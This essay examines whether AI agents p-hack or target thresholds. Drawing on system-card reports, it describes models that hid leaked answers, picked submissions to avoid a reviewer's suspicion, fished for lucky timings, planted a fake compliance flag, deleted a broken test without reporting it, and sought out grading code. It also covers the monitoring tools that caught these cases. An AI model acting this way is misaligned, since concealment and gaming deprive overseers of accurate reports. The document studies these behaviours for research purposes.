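People and language models can also make mistakes when they interpret a p-value that someone else calculated. *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania* (McShane, Gal and Duhachek, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on questions that researchers had previously gotten wrong. In one, cancer patients who wrote about their blessings lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and those who wrote about other people's misfortunes lived 7.5. The models had to say which group in this study had lived longer on average.

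McShane and colleagues asked models a question about the patients in a study and changed the p-value between versions, including a pair at 0.049 and 0.051. The correct answer was always the group with 8.2 months, because the question was only about those patients. The models treated results on the two sides of 0.05 as different in kind, as researchers had before them. Adding the American Statistical Association's advice against relying on a threshold did not help and may have made matters worse. Newer models were not necessarily better, though the comparison covered only models available by early 2025.

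The models could not steer the p-value, because it was fixed in the question. But the experiment shows that they responded to the location of the cutoff, which an agent would need to do to aim for it. An agent could also aim for 0.05 without making the models' mistake, if it knew that 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same but preferred 0.049 because journals do.

An agent can also report a false finding without any search. *Fisher-R1* (2026) describes an agent that noticed signs that a linear regression was unsuitable, ran it anyway and drew the wrong conclusion. A rank-based test correctly found no significant relationship. An unsuitable method can produce a p-value below 0.05, but one such result doesn't show that the agent chose the method to get below the threshold.

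### Where people and agents introduce bias

The studies of immigration and social policy provide the most direct comparison, because the agents used the same survey data as human research teams. The table also includes the evidence on journals and simulated data.

| Stage | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which analyses to try | Teams with different views on immigration favoured different measures and sets of countries | Agents with opposing assigned views drifted apart over ten rounds, but only in older models |
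| Which result to report | Manuscripts already show bunching when journals receive them | GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in 97 of 99 simulated datasets without an effect |
| What to conclude | The share of supportive results explained only about a third of the variation in teams' conclusions | Claude Code's favourable verdicts rose from 10% to 90% with similar estimates |

The human teams showed bias in their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues report that teams opposed to immigration found slightly more negative effects on average than neutral teams, but the same number in each group, two of 24, concluded that the hypothesis was true. Claude Code showed the opposite pattern, with similar estimates and very different conclusions. But nobody had told the human teams to confirm the hypothesis. When given only a belief, the agents hardly changed their estimates, and any change in their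 conclusions was too small to distinguish from chance.

Bias can enter earlier if a language model produces the data. A researcher might use one to judge from food diaries whether people ate less after a treatment, and reword the prompt until the answers show that they did. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, tried 11 prompts and settings on two tasks where the claimed effect did not exist. Settings that produced a false effect with one model did not produce one with the next model in 74% of cases on one task and 73% on the other. Thomas et al. therefore suggest committing to a prompt in advance and running the final analysis on a model released after that.

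This remedy removes the person's chance to adjust. The language model in such a study only labels texts and needn't have any information about the cutoff, so a cluster of p-values just below 0.05 would be evidence about the researcher. When an agent does the whole analysis at a user's request, the user's influence is harder to separate from the agent's. In the Meta case, the employee wanted a significant result and the agent suggested dropping unfavourable days.

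### Looking for a pile-up in agents' p-values

None of the agent results above comes from a test for bunching, an excess of p-values just below 0.05. Gunsilius and colleagues come closest. They plot the reported p-value for each simulated dataset against the corrected one, but they do this to illustrate how much their correction changes each result. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) also plots p-values with the 0.05 cutoff marked, but its agents stood in for the participants in psychology experiments and did not choose the analysis.

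There would probably be too few simulated datasets for a good test of bunching just below 0.05. GPT-6-Luna produced 97 significant p-values. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, about 19 would fall between 0.04 and 0.05, and chance could easily make that 12 or 27. The economics studies that found bunching in published research used tens of thousands of tests.

Only two of the 99 reported p-values were above 0.05, so a jump at that cutoff would be easier to find than a pile-up just below it. McCrary's test might detect the jump if even a few of the other p-values lay just below the cutoff. But almost all insignificant results are missing, whether near the cutoff or far from it, which would fit an agent that searches through unrelated analyses better than one that nudges near misses from 0.06 to 0.049.

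Larger collections of agents' work are becoming available. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) links to a post on whether AI agents p-hacked in 651 papers they wrote without human guidance. Such a collection contains far more test results than the simulations, but nobody knows which effects exist in real data, so a researcher again has to estimate the smooth curve. The agents' complete logs would help more, because they would show whether an agent stopped when it reached a p-value of 0.049 or found that value in its first analysis.

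## Developers' reports of models shaping results for a grader

Developers have complete logs of every task their models attempt in training and testing, which outside researchers rarely see, and can also inspect a model's internal calculations. Anthropic reported its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a language model available only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, in a *System Card* (2026). The card describes several episodes in which the model seems to have adjusted its results with a grader or reviewer in mind.

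### An answer that was too good

In one episode, the model had to estimate a number and was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that number as its estimate and didn't mention that it had seen the answer.

The model also gave a *confidence interval*, a range that should contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 95%. It deliberately widened this interval and wrote that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight". If the leaked answer were 0.917, for example, an interval from 0.80 to 0.98 might look like weak work, while one from 0.916 to 0.918 would be more precise than an honest analysis could plausibly achieve. An interval from 0.90 to 0.93 would avoid both problems.

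Anthropic also gives a shorter account of what appears to be the same episode, in which the model tried to solve the problem independently after seeing the answer and reasoned that its final answer shouldn't be too accurate. In the longer account, the model gave an exact estimate and changed only the interval. In both, it made its result look less precise than it could have.

Two tools gave some indication of what the model represented at each point. A language model calculates a long list of numbers, its *activations*, for each word or part of a word it processes. A *sparse autoencoder* separates these numbers into recurring patterns called features, which researchers label by reading the texts where each is strongest. An *activation verbalizer* is a language model, here an earlier version of Mythos Preview, trained to describe the activations in ordinary language.

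No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests the leak was an accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. While the model was choosing its interval, features for avoiding suspicion were active, and the verbalizer's output included "I need to avoid looking like I knew the ground truth". Verbalizers can invent details, but this output agrees with what the model had openly written, so the case doesn't depend on the verbalizer.

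### A window between passing and suspicion

An ordinary exam candidate stops at the pass mark of 70 because every further mark takes effort. A candidate with a stolen answer key can get any mark without effort, but a mark of 100 might prompt the board to investigate. She therefore aims for a mark high enough to pass but too low to make the board suspicious. The board announces the pass mark but probably not the mark at which it becomes suspicious, so she has to infer that upper limit.

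Suppose she thinks the board investigates marks above some cutoff that is equally likely to be anywhere from 90 to 100, and that an investigation would cost her 20 units. Each mark above 90 then adds 10 percentage points to the risk, which costs her 2 units on average. Where she lands depends on what a higher mark is worth to her:

- If each extra mark is worth even 0.1 units, perhaps as a matter of pride, she scores exactly 90.
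- If marks above 70 are worth nothing, every mark from 70 to 90 is equally good.
- If marks above 70 are worth nothing and each one also raises the risk slightly, she scores exactly 70.

A researcher who looked for bunching only at the pass mark would find it only in the last case. In the first case, the marks would bunch just below the lowest mark she thought might cause trouble.

Anthropic found Mythos Preview making this kind of choice while checking whether the model underperformed on purpose in tests of dangerous capabilities. The task was to train a program on some data and submit its predictions for other data. The model used administrator access to find the correct answers and the scoring code. It noted that the score was pass or fail, but that the log would also record the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the predictions and the correct answers. It then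 compared three possible submissions.

| Mean squared error | The model's written assessment |
|---|---|
| About 0 | Best possible score, but suspicious |
| 0.89 | Still very good, and more reasonable |
| 3.71 | Definitely reasonable, and clearly passes |

After switching its choice several times, the model submitted the option with an error of 0.89. All three options would have passed. The cutoff was probably 5.3, the figure Anthropic gives for what appears to be the same task.

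If the model's only aim had been to pass with as little attention as possible, 3.71 would have been the better choice. But it had also written that a lower error would be impressive if the figure was just for the log. Of its three options, it chose the one closest to the level it considered suspicious without reaching it. The pass mark was in the code it had read, but it had to guess what a reviewer would find suspicious.

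Anthropic doesn't consider this a central example of deliberate underperformance, because the model's stated aim was to hide cheating rather than ability. A comment in the scoring code also described the exploit as an interesting capability to observe, and the model cited this as a reason to think the exploit might be allowed. Even so, the model chose its submission partly by how each option would look to a reviewer.

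Higher scores drew more human attention in this group of tests, because people reviewed every trial that reached the maximum score. But software also checked every transcript for cheating, and Anthropic excluded trials with problems from its results, so a lower score offered no protection from that check. Holding back helps a model avoid detection only if the evaluator's suspicion depends on the score, so checking trials at random or checking all of them removes this reason to hold back.

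#### Other ways of handling a chance to cheat

The case came from a review of 1,000 test transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them for signs of deliberate underperformance and other odd behaviour, and a researcher read the ones with high ratings. In nine of those, the model being tested had found a way to cheat and decided what to do about it.

| What the model did | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Submitted a worse result to stay within the intent of the task | 4 |
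| Submitted the high-scoring result from cheating | 2 |
| Altered the scoring system so that it always returned a perfect score | 2 |
| Submitted a worse result from cheating, to look less suspicious | 1 |

In five of these nine transcripts, the model submitted a worse result than it could have, but in four of those five it was avoiding cheating. Some of the tasks were pass or fail, and the honest result sometimes passed anyway and sometimes scored zero. Someone who saw only the scores couldn't have told whether the model was avoiding cheating or concealing something.

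The four transcripts with a perfect score or the full benefit of cheating are also evidence against a general habit of keeping results below the level that would raise suspicion. A model that consistently tried to avoid attention would be unlikely to make a scoring system return perfect scores.

An experimenter could test whether a model adjusts its results to avoid suspicion by letting the answer to an estimation task leak and telling the model that reviewers check any interval narrower than 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, depending on the run. If the model's intervals stayed just wide enough to avoid a check as the threshold changed, it would be aiming for the threshold. If it gave an interval of about 0.03 every time, it would be relying on a general idea of what looks plausible.

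### Fishing for a record

In another case, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After finishing the optimization, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind", that reran identical code. A program's running time varies slightly by chance, and the model was waiting for a lucky measurement. Its notes gave the stable median as about 7.58 microseconds but recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST".

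That record is only 1.4% below the median, or about two standard deviations, and the program itself hadn't become any faster. If the times follow a bell curve, a single run has a 2.3% chance of being that fast, so 100 runs of the same code have about a 90% chance of including at least one.

The model selected from repeated runs, as a candidate does by resitting an exam, but it was trying to set a record time rather than reach a pass mark. It therefore had no natural point at which to stop, and more runs move the reported time further from the typical one. The same thing happens when an agent reports the lowest of 20 p-values.

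The model was open about what it was doing, and one of its notes reads "Pure grind — same code, lucky measurement". Anthropic presents the episode as an example of the model showing poorer judgment than Anthropic's researchers, not as deception. Still, someone who read only the "new best" would be misled.

In a separate test, which timed a program for training a language model, Mythos Preview moved the real calculation into a function outside the timed part, so that the timed part only looked up the result. This trick lowers the recorded time on every run, regardless of luck. Neither episode shows any sign that the model held back to make its result look plausible.

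### Signs of a grader in the activations but not in the text

The model's written reasoning and notes revealed the leaked answer, the choice of 0.89 and the search for a lucky time. Anthropic also describes two training episodes in which the verbalizer's output mentioned a grader but the text never did.

In one case, the instructions prohibited macros, Python and scripts. The model used macros anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True" at the top of its script. Nothing in the script used this variable, so it was apparently there to fool an automated check. The verbalizer described it as a "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and also produced guesses about what the grader would check.

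The other task was to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke a different test that had previously passed. The model then deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it and that this one was an old, redundant version. It reported that all five tests passed but did not mention the deletion. The verbalizer's output mentioned a grader for about 10% of the words or word pieces, including a concern about being penalized for deleting tests.

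In both episodes, the model removed or falsified evidence that its work had broken a rule or damaged something. Neither involved a numerical cutoff, but they matter here because a model that represents a grader without writing about it might also aim for a threshold without writing about it. Its logs would then look the same as those of a model that had reached the threshold through training alone.

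This evidence is weaker than an openly written plan. The instructions for the test-fixing task stated that most of the reward came from making the failing tests pass, so some grading-related activity is likely even if it had no influence on the deletion. The verbalizer might also have produced the motive that any reader would guess from a false compliance marker. For the deleted test, the sparse autoencoder showed a feature for knowingly breaking rules but none for graders. Anthropic suspects the autoencoder was too small to have learned one.

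Anthropic also did not test whether the grader-related activity caused the behaviour in these two cases. Researchers can do this by strengthening or weakening a pattern in the activations and checking whether the model behaves differently. In another episode, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for risky code was active. Weakening the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means, but moderately strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. An active feature for avoiding suspicion could therefore be either encouraging concealment or inhibiting it.

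### How common such cases are

Anthropic reports that, during internal testing, earlier versions of the model tried to conceal actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Its automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, and none by the final version. However, the final version produced the submission with an error of 0.89, which was found in a set of 403 test transcripts.

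These rates aren't comparable, because ordinary coding work rarely gives a model a leaked answer or access to the scoring code. It would be more useful to know how often the model conceals something when it has the opportunity and a reason. The rate in the flagged transcripts is one in nine, but there are far too few cases for an estimate, and Sonnet 4.6 flagged those transcripts because they looked unusual.

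Anthropic also chose which episodes to describe in detail. These episodes show that the model can shape a result to avoid suspicion, but they are the kind of striking anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues warn against relying on.

The monitoring could also have missed cases. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's tests of a later model, points out that monitoring written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. It adds that the evaluators were mostly models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Both points apply to Mythos Preview too, since Sonnet 4.6 flagged the transcripts and an earlier version of Mythos Preview was the verbalizer. Anthropic also acknowledges an incident that may have unintentionally affected how the model uses its written reasoning.

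#### Where the habit came from

Anthropic tested how Mythos Preview's behaviour changed during post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It cut off transcripts just before misbehaviour occurred and had the versions of the model from before and after post-training continue them. Post-training had made cheating on tasks considerably more common, but deception and concealment modestly less common.

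A pass-mark reward could explain this difference, because it rewards cheating that gets past the verifier but gives nothing extra for concealment unless the grader would have penalized visible cheating. The tendency to conceal may instead come from the human writing the model was first trained on, which contains many examples of people hiding what they have done. But the transcripts came from a post-trained model, and the earlier version may simply have continued the pattern in them.

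### Later models

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a single newer model, includes a more systematic test of what models do after seeing data they have been told not to use. All the Claude models tested occasionally hid that they had seen such data, so the behaviour isn't limited to early versions of Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was dishonest about as often as the others, but it was much more likely to volunteer that it had seen leaked information.

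The models were less likely to admit using the data when the test called this "cheating". They may have concealed more because they expected worse consequences, or they may not have regarded an accidental glimpse as cheating.

The newer model also showed more signs of reasoning about graders than Claude Opus 4.8 did, and almost never put this reasoning into words. Anthropic found this reasoning disproportionately in training environments with graders the model could exploit. It became more common during training and was less common in deployment. We would expect this if training reinforces attention to the grader wherever that attention leads to more passes.

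In one training episode, a coding project's history contained the reference solution, and nothing prohibited looking at it. Mythos 5 used the solution, then justified one of its choices partly as good engineering and didn't mention the solution in its report. A newer verbalizer described this as reasoning that had to look like good practice "not just 'matching the grader'". Anthropic warns that such descriptions can be invented and don't establish that the model acted on the ideas they mention.

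Models also look for information about how a grader works. During training, Mythos Preview once searched its files until it found the grading criteria, and a feature for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that agents involved in a security incident seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. A model that finds the scoring code doesn't have to infer the pass mark, but it may still have to guess what a reviewer would find suspicious.

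Anthropic suppressed grader-related activity in Mythos 5 during coding tasks to test whether it affects behaviour. Suppressing it changed how the model communicated, including its habit of emphasising that it was following instructions, which depended on this activity. The false "No_macro_used" marker may have been an extreme form of the same habit. Anthropic saw no significant effect on more serious kinds of misbehaviour. The experiment is therefore causal evidence that representing a grader affects how a model describes its work, but it didn't test whether this also affects how far past a threshold the model's results land.
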